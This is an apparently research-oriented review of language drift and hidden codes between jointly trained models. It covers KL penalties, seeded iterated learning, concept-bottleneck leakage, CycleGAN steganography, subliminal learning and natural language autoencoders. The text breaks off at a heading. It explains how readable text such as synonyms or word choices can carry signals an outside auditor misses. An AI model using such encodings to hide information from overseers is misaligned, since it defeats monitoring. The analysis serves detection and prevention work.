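A change in the meaning of an ordinary word is hard to notice after training, so most research on language drift has tried to prevent drift during training, using measures called anchors. Some anchors score the text, some give the writer human examples to imitate, and some keep the reader fixed. A private code can still develop in any part of the exchange that the anchor does not constrain.

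Researchers tested several early anchors on the translation game from French through English to German. The English message corresponds to the profile. Human translations exist in all three languages, so researchers can measure drift in the English and translation success in the German on the same sentences.

### Scores for ordinary wording

To keep the English from drifting, Lee and colleagues had a separate language model rate each message $m$ for fluency and added the rating to the first translator's reward:

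$$R = \log p_{\text{reader}}(\text{German} \mid m) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(m),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. They also tried a second anchor, based on photographs. The table gives BLEU scores with a language model that learned from Wikipedia articles.

| What training changed | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Neither translator | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second translator | 27.2 | 22.4 |
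| Both, no anchor | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, fluency score | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, fluency score and photographs | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The fluency score restored much of the lost English. It also improved the German, so it had no cost in task performance.

Much of the recovery was in grammar, though. Lee and colleagues measured what share of the words in the human translation the first translator also produced. With the fluency score, that share rose from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives.

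Some words also acquired new meanings. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two. The second translator had learned the new meaning and translated "punk" into the German for "child". Lee and colleagues saw such swaps mainly in models with no anchor, but also in models with the fluency score. A fluency score probably does little to prevent them, because a sentence like "A punk sits at a table" is good English.

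Most current systems use a KL penalty, which ties the text to human language more closely than a fluency score does. Both penalize improbable text, but a KL penalty also penalizes a model for becoming too predictable. A fluency score alone is highest for a model that always produces the most probable sentence. This may be why Lee's translator overused common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in many text collections but rare in captions.

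The reference model also reads the user's history, which a separate language model does not. A KL penalty therefore partly protects meanings that the original model already used correctly, but it does much less to protect vague phrases that the model might have written about anyone. The penalty was not enough in the picture game that Lazaridou and colleagues studied, where people understood the penalized speaker less well than the original.

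### Photographs as a second check

Each sentence in Lee's dataset describes a photograph. The researchers used a separate model that had learned to match photographs with human captions, and kept it fixed. They rewarded the first translator when this model matched the translator's English to the right photograph. Calling a "child" a "punk" should lower the reward, because the matching model has learned from how people use both words.

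Photographs alone improved the English only a little, partly because the matching model doesn't need good grammar. Combined with the fluency score, they raised the English score by another two points and the German score by one. Lee and colleagues found no swapped words like "punk" in the models that used both.

The choice of text for the fluency score mattered at least as much as the photographs. A language model trained on image captions raised the English score to about 25 without photographs, higher than the Wikipedia model reached with them. Adding photographs still raised the score by a little over one point with each of the better language models.

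This anchor constrains the text only where it describes something the matching model can detect in a photograph. A profile may need to report that someone wants to be told when an answer is uncertain, which no photograph shows. But a profile system could still include a reader that, like the matching model, has its own task and never adapts to the writer.

### Replaying human text

Another anchor keeps human examples in the training throughout. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied this in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. The loss has two parts:

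$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}.$$

The first term falls as the two models do better at the task, and the second falls as the writer gets better at imitating human text. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested several values of the anchor's weight, $\alpha$, in the translation game. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift but reduced the gain in German by about 0.1 and 2.8 points, respectively.

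The protection also failed in longer runs. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the English suddenly deteriorated after about 150,000 steps, and that a larger $\alpha$ only delayed this. At about the same point, the two parts of the loss began to push the writer's weights in opposite directions. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the data, because the human examples came from recorded talks and the task used image captions.

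A profile system would face a similar problem, since few collections of human-written profiles exist, and those may describe other kinds of people or preferences. Human-written examples also train only the summarizer, so the reward model could still learn that "asks practical questions" indicates a dislike of warnings, even if a person wrote that phrase.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues wanted an anchor that needs no further human text once training has begun. They adapted an idea from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples produced by the one before, so irregular features that are hard to learn tend to disappear. In seeded iterated learning, the first generation already knows a human language. For a writer and a reader, the procedure is:

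1. Start with a writer and a reader that have learned from human text. These are the students.
2. Copy both to make a pair of teachers, and train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Let the teacher writer produce messages for many examples, always choosing its most probable next word.
4. Train the student writer to imitate those messages, also for a limited number of steps.
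5. Keep the student writer fixed while the student reader learns to do the task with its messages.
6. Copy the improved students to make new teachers, and repeat.

The teachers may drift a little in step 2, but the student writer never receives the task reward directly. It learns only from the teacher's messages, and too briefly to pick up every odd habit. Lu and colleagues found that the student's English was usually more probable than the teacher's under a separate language model, which suggests that imitation removes some of the drift. In a smaller game with invented words, too little joint training in step 2 made the task hard to learn, and too much produced teachers that had already drifted.

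In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German by 12.6 points with no loss in English. Keeping the writer fixed throughout raised German by only 5.3 points, less than half the gain from either of the other methods.

Seeded iterated learning protects the language only while training uses the method. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary joint training, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score kept improving.

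The method also never returns to human text, and the writer it produced gave real human translations lower probability than a writer that kept seeing human examples did. Lu and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in their follow-up by including the human examples in the teachers' loss, while the student still only imitates the teacher. This version had the highest English score of the methods they compared, its German was about as good as that of the others, and it avoided the late deterioration.

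Limited imitation should remove complicated habits more easily than simple ones. A student could quickly learn and pass on a simple, consistent rule such as "write 'This user' for people under thirty". No one has tested the method on a code like that, but nothing in the procedure distinguishes private meanings from public ones if both are used consistently.

### More tasks and more partners

A word is easier to repurpose if it matters for only one task. Suppose a reward model uses "poetic" to mean that someone wants short answers. If it also has to predict from the same word who will enjoy poems, the private meaning will make those predictions less accurate.

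In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied pairs of agents in which one writes instructions in natural language and the other carries them out. They proved that training on many tasks eliminates changes in the instructions' meaning in a family of signalling games, and found that it reduces them in a complex strategy game. Training on many tasks also helped the agents learn from fewer examples.

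If the agents swapped "cats" and "dogs" across every task, they would still earn the full reward, so the protection must depend partly on their starting point. It also covers only distinctions that at least one task requires. For example, a thousand questions about tone would not stop the agents from using the opening words of a profile to indicate the user's age.

Other researchers have varied the partners instead. According to Lu and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) trained a population of agents so that no pair could stray far from the common language. A profile system could do the same by sending each profile to several reward models. But if those models all learn from the same summarizer, they can all learn the same code. Partners that train separately, or not at all, protect better against this.

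### Which model moves in current systems

Recent profile systems mostly use simpler anchors than these, usually a KL penalty, a frozen reader or both. The systems differ mainly in which model can change while the writer learns.

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trains a writer to summarize a person's past activity, such as book reviews or film ratings. A frozen predictor uses the summary to choose that person's next item from four options. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangPTune, which trains a profile writer and a recommender in turn.

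*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes BLUE, a system that uses a frozen embedding model to turn text into vectors. BLUE rewards a profile whose vector lies close to that of the next item the user chooses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes criteria for grading answers to a question and a judge uses them to pick the better of two answers.

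| System | Reader while the writer learns | Reader's own training | Pressure on the writer's text | Starting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUS | Changing | At the same time | KL penalty towards the original writer | None beyond the chat model's own training |
| RLPF | Frozen | None | KL penalty towards the original writer; length reward | The same |
| POPI | Frozen | Optional, afterwards | KL penalty towards the original writer | The same |
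| LangPTune | Fixed during the writer's turn | In turn with the writer | KL penalty towards the previous version of the writer; in one variant, also towards the original | The same |
| BLUE | Frozen | Optional, afterwards | KL penalty towards a reference writer; reward for usable text | The same |
| Rubric-ARM | Fixed during the writer's turn | In turn with the writer, judge first | Reward only for the judge's correctness | Synthetic examples of criteria and judgments |

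#### A reader that never changes

RLPF is the strictest of these designs because its predictor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, never learns from the summaries. Training the summarizer made its summaries about 13% better for predicting the next item, averaged over three datasets.

The remaining risk is that the writer will learn quirks of this predictor. Wu and colleagues checked for this with a second predictor, PaLM-2 S. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 67% for films and from 69% to 73% for books, so much of what the writer had learned was useful to another predictor too. However, both predictors are Google models and might share some quirks.

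It is hard to tell from these experiments how much accuracy is lost by using a frozen reader. Wu and colleagues also trained a predictor directly on the task, and it reached 94% accuracy, while the frozen predictors in their tables got about half to three-quarters of the choices right. But the trained predictor failed completely at other tasks, so it would be a poor reader for a general-purpose profile.

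RLPF also rewards summaries for staying below a target length. Longer summaries generally gave better predictions, but an automated rater rated them worse as summaries. Some trained summaries contained stock phrases such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". A phrase that appears in everyone's summary carries no information about any of them, and could become a signal only if the summarizer began to include it more often for some kinds of people than for others.

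#### A reader that learns afterwards

*POPI* freezes its answer generator while the summarizer learns, and can then train the generator on the finished summaries. The summarizer no longer changes at that stage, so the two models cannot develop a code by adapting to each other. The generator can still learn any private meanings already in the summaries.

In its results on ELIX, a dataset of explanations for readers at five educational levels, the summary shifted the generator's probabilities towards the preferred answer 71% of the time before this second stage. Training the generator raised this to 80%, although the summaries were the same. The generator may simply have become better at acting on plain descriptions, or it may have learned associations that an outside reader would miss. When GPT-4o judged the answers the generator wrote, the second stage made almost no difference.

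*POPI* also compares this order with unrestricted alternation between the two models, using smaller versions of both. After both models had trained, the two arrangements were about equally accurate, at 80% and 79%, so keeping the generator frozen at first did not clearly reduce accuracy. The summaries from unrestricted alternation were much less useful to the original generator, but they also averaged 2,048 tokens, against 223 for the two-stage method. Nearly all of them probably ran until they reached a length limit, which could explain some of the difference even without a private code.

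This approach may work less well on other data. On AlignX, a collection of forum discussions, a generator trained on raw user data usually did better than one trained on the summaries. *POPI* suggests that the summarizer may leave out information that a trained generator could use but a frozen one cannot.

The KL penalty has a modest effect. When the researchers multiplied its weight by five, accuracy on ELIX fell from 72% to 69%. The average length was 198 tokens at the lowest weight, 53 at the middle weight and 132 at the highest. Each setting had only one run, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

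#### Two models that take turns

LangPTune trains its recommender and profile writer in turns over five rounds. In each round, the recommender first learns from the current profiles, and the writer then learns to improve the recommender's rankings. Each model stays fixed during the other's turn, but the two can still adapt to each other over several rounds.

Gao and colleagues also trained each side alone. This is a fairer test of a frozen reader than the PLUS experiments were, because the recommender starts with an embedding model that can already compare texts, whereas the static reward models in PLUS apparently couldn't do their task. The table gives NDCG, a ranking score. When there is one correct item, NDCG is $1/\log_2(1+\text{rank})$ if the item is among the top 20 and zero otherwise.

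| What training changed | Gemma, films | Gemma, books | Llama, films | Llama, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 0.029 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.175 |
| Recommender only | 0.044 | 0.198 | 0.046 | 0.210 |
| Writer only | 0.036 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.045 | 0.274 | 0.049 | 0.239 |

Training the writer alone achieved between about half and three-quarters of the gain from training both, so a writer can improve a good deal when trained with a competent frozen reader. Some of the remaining gain surely comes from the recommender getting better at its task, since training the recommender alone also helped in every case.

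The KL penalty in LangPTune compares the writer with its own previous version, and Gao and colleagues say that this preserves readability. But it limits the speed of change more than the total distance. If every update reaches its ideal solution, the probability of a profile $p$ after $T$ updates is

$$\pi_T(p) \propto \pi_0(p)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} U_t(p)\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original writer, $U_t$ is the ranking reward at step $t$, and $\eta$ controls the size of the updates. Small advantages therefore accumulate. Suppose a phrase appears in one profile in 200 and raises the reward by 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, the value Gao and colleagues used, it would appear in about 43% of profiles after 500 updates and in almost all of them after 1,000. A penalty of the same strength towards the original writer would keep it at about one in 200. Real updates fall well short of the ideal,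 so the actual drift would be slower.

For the version that used the smaller Gemma model, the researchers added a second penalty for moving away from the original writer. They set this penalty's weight to zero for the Llama version, but they trained only Llama's last four layers, which probably also limited how far it moved. People could still use the Llama version's profiles to predict choices about as well as before training.

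#### A reward for usable text

Tan and colleagues worried that a reward based only on vectors would not ensure that BLUE's profiles were useful as language. They therefore added a multiple-choice question, in which a language model reads the profile and tries to pick the user's next item. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward.

This resembles the photograph check in the translation game, because the profile has to work for a second reader with a different task. But here the second reader is the same model that writes the profile. Although training does not directly teach it to answer the question, each update to the writer also changes how it answers. If it began to write "classic tastes" for people who buy running shoes, it might also interpret the phrase that way. A separate frozen model would be a better substitute for a stranger reading the profile.

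#### Criteria for a judge

Rubric-ARM first trains two models, a writer of grading criteria and a judge, on synthetic examples of criteria and judgments. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, also begin with a supervised stage. After this stage, Rubric-ARM alternates between training the judge and training the writer, starting with the judge. Rubric-ARROW also alternates between the two.

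Xu and colleagues train the judge before the criteria writer to keep training stable. While the criteria are fixed, the judge's updates vary only with whether its decisions are correct. The writer's updates also vary with the criteria it generates, and the researchers prove that this makes them noisier under certain assumptions about early training. Training the judge first may also help preserve meaning, because the judge learns from conventional criteria before the writer starts to change them.

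The judge also earns a format reward for discussing each criterion before deciding. This makes it mention the criteria, but does not check that it interprets them as a person would.

A private code could convey less here than in a profile, because the writer of the criteria sees only the question, which the judge also sees. The criteria therefore cannot reveal any hidden fact about a user, but they could still mislead someone who audits the judge. If "gives vivid examples" came to mean "is short", the criteria would look sensible while the judge applied a different standard.

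### Why a penalty on wording can leave a one-bit code intact

A length limit does not prevent a one-bit code, such as opening a profile with "This user" for people under thirty and "The user" for everyone else.

A fluency score may not penalize such a code, because the two openings get the same score if they are equally probable. Word counts across all profiles would not reveal the code either if half the users are under thirty and the original summarizer used each opening half the time, because the code changes only which users get which opening.

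A KL penalty does charge for the code. Let $b$ be the user's age group, and suppose that the original summarizer's wording did not depend on it. The average penalty before weighting is then

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid b) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] = I(b; Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained summarizer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one, $I(b;Z)$ is the information that the text $Z$ carries about the age group and $\bar{\pi}$ is the mix of texts across both groups. In the example, the mix has not changed, so the whole divergence of 0.69 is information about age.

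If all predictions are equally confident and well calibrated, a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 61.6% offsets the penalty for using the code at the higher weight in PLUS, 0.01. At the lower weight, 0.001, a rise to 60.2% is enough. The code can therefore be worthwhile even if age is only a weak guide to preferences.

A much heavier penalty could remove the incentive, but it would also affect honest descriptions. The formula is the same if $b$ is a preference for short answers and is stated openly in the text. If the original summarizer did not detect that preference, stating it plainly incurs at least as large a penalty as a hidden signal with the same information. The penalty weight would have to be at least 1 to rule out every one-bit code, including one that predicts the user's choices perfectly. At that weight, the summarizer would have no incentive to learn to report any preference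 that the original model had missed.

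## How readable text can carry information it does not state

### One bit in a synonym

A profile in the P-2 dataset only has to show whether a user puts honesty or helpfulness first. If the two types are equally common, that takes one bit, as much information as the result of a coin toss. English has plenty of room for one bit, because many pairs of words mean almost the same thing. Suppose the summarizer only ever writes these two profiles:

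> The user likes brief, well-organized answers.

> The user likes concise, well-organized answers.

Suppose the summarizer gives every user one of two fluent descriptions that are true of almost anyone and differ only in one adjective. It writes "concise" for users who put honesty first and "brief" for the rest. The stated content is then the same for everyone, so the reward model can identify the kind of user only from the adjective.

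The reward model can learn this like any other association. Take questions where one answer admits uncertainty and the other is more helpful, and suppose users always choose according to their type:

| Word in the profile | Lead the reward model gives the honest answer | Its probability that the user picks the honest answer | An outside reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| concise | +1.5 | 82% | 50% |
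| brief | −1.5 | 18% | 50% |

The reward model's average loss is 0.20, and the outside reader's is 0.69. A plain statement that the user values honesty would supply no more information than the adjective does. A user who changed "concise" to "brief" because she preferred the shorter word would reverse the predictions.

An adjective can carry information about a type even if the match is imperfect. One that fits the type 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that fits 75% of the time carries 0.19. Weak tendencies are also more reliable when combined. If three independent word choices each fit 80% of the time, the majority of them fits about 90% of the time. Each extra two-way choice doubles the number of groups that a profile can distinguish. Two choices would cover the four types in P-4, and ten would cover 1,024 groups, more than the number of people in the PRISM training data.

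Researchers have found hidden signals in several other systems that put something readable between two trained models.

### Signals in the choice of words

Selective rationalization is a way to build a text classifier that shows its evidence. A selector picks a few words from a text, and a predictor predicts the label from those words alone. Developers usually train the two together for accuracy and present the selected words as the reason for the prediction.

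*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a loophole in which the selector could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then be right every time, but the selected words would explain nothing.

Yu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained an earlier system, by Lei and colleagues, to judge from beer reviews whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews open with the colour, so they suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a good review and others to signal a bad one. The system reached 76.4% accuracy on reviews outside its training data, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the whole text.

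The problem was clearer when they gave the selector a prediction of the label before it picked any words. Their remedy was a third model, which tries to predict the label from the words left over. Training rewards the selector for making this model fail, so that it has to pick the words that matter. On a balanced version of the beer task, where a model that read everything scored 87.1%, the results were:

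| How the selector works | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei's system | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Sees a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Sees a predicted label, with the third model | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, the trained predictor does almost as well with the selected words as with the full text, yet the leftover words contain more usable evidence than they would if the selection had been random. The selector apparently passed on the label without picking the words that justified it. The third model largely corrected this, and accuracy dropped by less than two points. On a similar dataset where people had marked the relevant passages, the third model raised the share of selected words inside those passages from 68% to 86%.

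This remedy is hard to apply to profiles. A selector divides a text into the part it selects and the remainder, but writing a profile takes nothing out of the user's history, so there is no remainder to check.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an even more extreme case when they tested L2X, a method that trains a pixel selector together with a predictor, on images of handwritten digits. Given only one selected pixel per image, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel shows almost nothing of a digit's shape, but its position among 784 pixels can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

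They exposed the code by training a separate evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels. The evaluator learned what the visible pixels indicate, but it could not learn the selector's code because the selector had not chosen those pixels. When given the pixels that L2X had selected, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Their own method, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random selections, while the selector learns to suit it. REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. They also compared four methods for detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The three that trained selector and predictor together all scored at least 73%, but the evaluator's accuracy with their selections was only 52% to 54%. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 of the X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and the next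 best method 2.29.

Jethani and colleagues warn that an evaluator trained on the selector's own choices could learn the code. A new reward model trained on a finished summarizer's profiles could learn it too, so it would not count as an outside reader. The nearest equivalent to REAL-X would be a reward model trained on profiles whose wording varies at random while the content stays the same. Whether a profile used "brief" or "concise" would then predict nothing, so the summarizer would gain nothing by choosing between them.

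### Concept scores with extra information

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as "fur" and "tail", and then predicts a label from those scores alone. A user can inspect and correct the scores, much as she might edit a PLUS profile. The scores are usually tied more closely to the named concepts than PLUS statements are to their ordinary meaning, because people label the concepts in the training data, while nobody labels the statements in a PLUS profile.

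Concept bottleneck models can still leak information about the label through their concept scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts should be useless. But the model can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

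Joint training can reward a model for encoding label information in small changes to concept scores. Lowering the score for "fur" from 95% to 94% when the animal does have fur adds only about 0.01 to the concept loss. If that change distinguishes between two equally common animals, it can reduce the label loss by up to 0.69. A user who correctly sets "fur" to 100% removes this signal, which may make the prediction worse.

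A model's outputs can carry unstated information even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a model to score digits for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second model to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true label for both concepts was always "no", so the labels alone would give 50% accuracy, but the second model reached 69%. A score for "is a four" also reflects how much a digit resembles a four, and the second model had learned to use that resemblance.

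In another experiment, they trained both parts together on a task that depended on three independent facts, but gave the model concepts for only two. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Predictions based only on the true values of the two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two named concepts must also have carried the missing fact.

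Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled score for the missing fact and, in a separate experiment, making the concept scores uncorrelated, but neither stopped the leakage. A more effective remedy is to replace each score with a yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. Accuracy was high with numerical scores but fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values, as it should for such datasets.

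A profile is already closer to yes-or-no values than to scores, because each word is either present or absent. But it contains many words, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about an image.

Yes-or-no concepts also tend to reduce accuracy, because the list of concepts rarely covers everything relevant. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel for information the named concepts miss, and let the model account for which concepts tend to occur together. They report that the model's accuracy was competitive with that of leaky models, while its concepts were much more accurate and user corrections worked much better. A profile system could similarly keep a vector beside the text. This would give up the aim of personalizing from text alone, but users would at least know that the system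 was also using information outside the text.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot be accurate, and its explanations are also incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well even after a user has corrected every concept, and shows that such models can leak and still respond properly to corrections.

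The argument is weaker for profiles, because a summarizer can write down any preference that English can express, while a concept model can't add "scales" to a fixed list. The proposed training would help with a code based on the choice between "brief" and "concise", because it would penalize a reward model whose predictions got worse after an honest edit. It might not remove a hidden signal of the user's age if her edits left that signal in place. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts worries about fairness and privacy as legitimate, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks.

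### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and the other turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards both networks for producing realistic images and for reproducing the original after a round trip.

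A network that turned photographs into maps stored detail that maps normally leave out, using variations of shade too faint for people to see. A second network used this detail to reconstruct the photographs. In one example, the reconstruction had the right pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to disrupt the reconstruction almost completely, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

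The second network adapted to this arrangement, so that as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra, invisible layer for the missing detail, so that the networks wouldn't have to encode it in the picture, but they didn't test this.

The hidden signal appeared without anyone asking for it, because the training required more information than a map could openly show. PLUS creates less pressure to hide information, since its reward model has to predict choices rather than reconstruct the user's history. A fifty-word profile also has enough room to state the most useful preferences openly.

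### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these systems, the reader learned to use the signal by being trained on it for a task. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model, the student, to imitate the sequences. The share of the student's answers that named owls as its favourite animal rose by 48 percentage points.

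Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, repeated the experiment with ordinary English. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano told to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. They used another model to discard unfaithful paraphrases and removed any that mentioned the animal or used related words. When the animal was the dolphin, a student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose it 19.1 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant.

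The increase in preference was about as large when the sentences insulted the animal. Paraphrases of claims that dolphins are vicious bullies, for example, still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Nobody systematically checked the paraphrases by hand, so slight differences in meaning may remain, but the wording evidently transmitted the preference far more than the stated content did.

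The signal may be as simple as how often certain symbols appear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

#### How much a shared base model matters

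Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original experiments, the preference passed between models built on the same base model but not between models built on different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

Tang and colleagues found that a shared base is a great help but not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students and compared them with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

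| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Ordinary text has produced stronger transfer between model families. Draganov and colleagues passed on preferences through answers to everyday instructions, after filtering out references to the subject of the preference. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that later work found people and AI judges can often still identify the preference from those answers. Transfer to an unrelated model may therefore depend partly on traces that an outside reader can find.

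#### Remedies for subliminal learning

Filtering the text by content has not worked reliably, but changing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, can help. In one setup in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), student models mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers under the system prompt they were trained with, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

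Feng and colleagues argue that the transfer is stronger when training restricts how a model can change. When they trained all of a student model's weights on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, the student named cats 3% of the time. It did so 87% of the time when they used the smallest version of LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues' explanation looks better than Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect depends on LoRA, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights.

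A KL penalty had a similar effect in a related experiment, where student models learned from preference pairs selected using a biased model. The bias didn't transfer under a weak penalty but did under a stronger one. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's bias is a simple way to fit the data. The result may not carry over to PLUS, because its penalty applies to the summarizer, whereas theirs applied to the model that learned from the data. But it suggests that keeping a model close to its starting point may not stop it from picking up hidden signals.

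#### Summarizers and reward models from the same family

Nam and colleagues paired each reward model with a summarizer from the same family. The three-billion-parameter reward models started from the same model as their summarizers, the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest. The smaller reward model started from a different model than its summarizer.

The matched pair scored 69.85% and the mismatched pair 69.4%, so quirks of shared weights probably explain little of the gain on P-2. This doesn't rule out a code that the two models learned together, because the reward model can learn what "concise" signals from the preference data, whatever model it started from.

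Subliminal learning also differs from PLUS in that the student learns to produce the teacher's text, while the reward model in PLUS learns to predict choices from the summarizer's text. A summarizer and reward model from different model families would start with fewer shared quirks, but joint training could still teach them to use the choice of a synonym as a private signal.

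## A close parallel: models trained together to describe and rebuild activations

Anthropic researchers trained pairs of models that closely resemble a summarizer and a reward model, and looked for private codes between them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. One model describes a language model's activations in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The two are trained together and rewarded only when the second succeeds.

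### From an activation to text and back

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and revises the list at each layer. The list at a given layer is called an activation. It contains information about the text so far and about what the model may write next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

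A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation, which is a list of numbers, into English and back. Its activation verbalizer takes an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$ of under 500 tokens. Its activation reconstructor is trained to reproduce $h$ from $z$.

| | PLUS | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| What the writer receives | A user's earlier choices | An activation |
| What the writer produces | A profile | An explanation |
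| What the reader produces | Scores for two answers | A copy of the activation |
| What training rewards | A high probability for the user's real choice | A close match between copy and original |

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

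Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big], \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, turns the loss into a score that is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one.

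As in PLUS, both models change on every batch, and the verbalizer learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. The relabelling argument therefore applies here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

### The warm start

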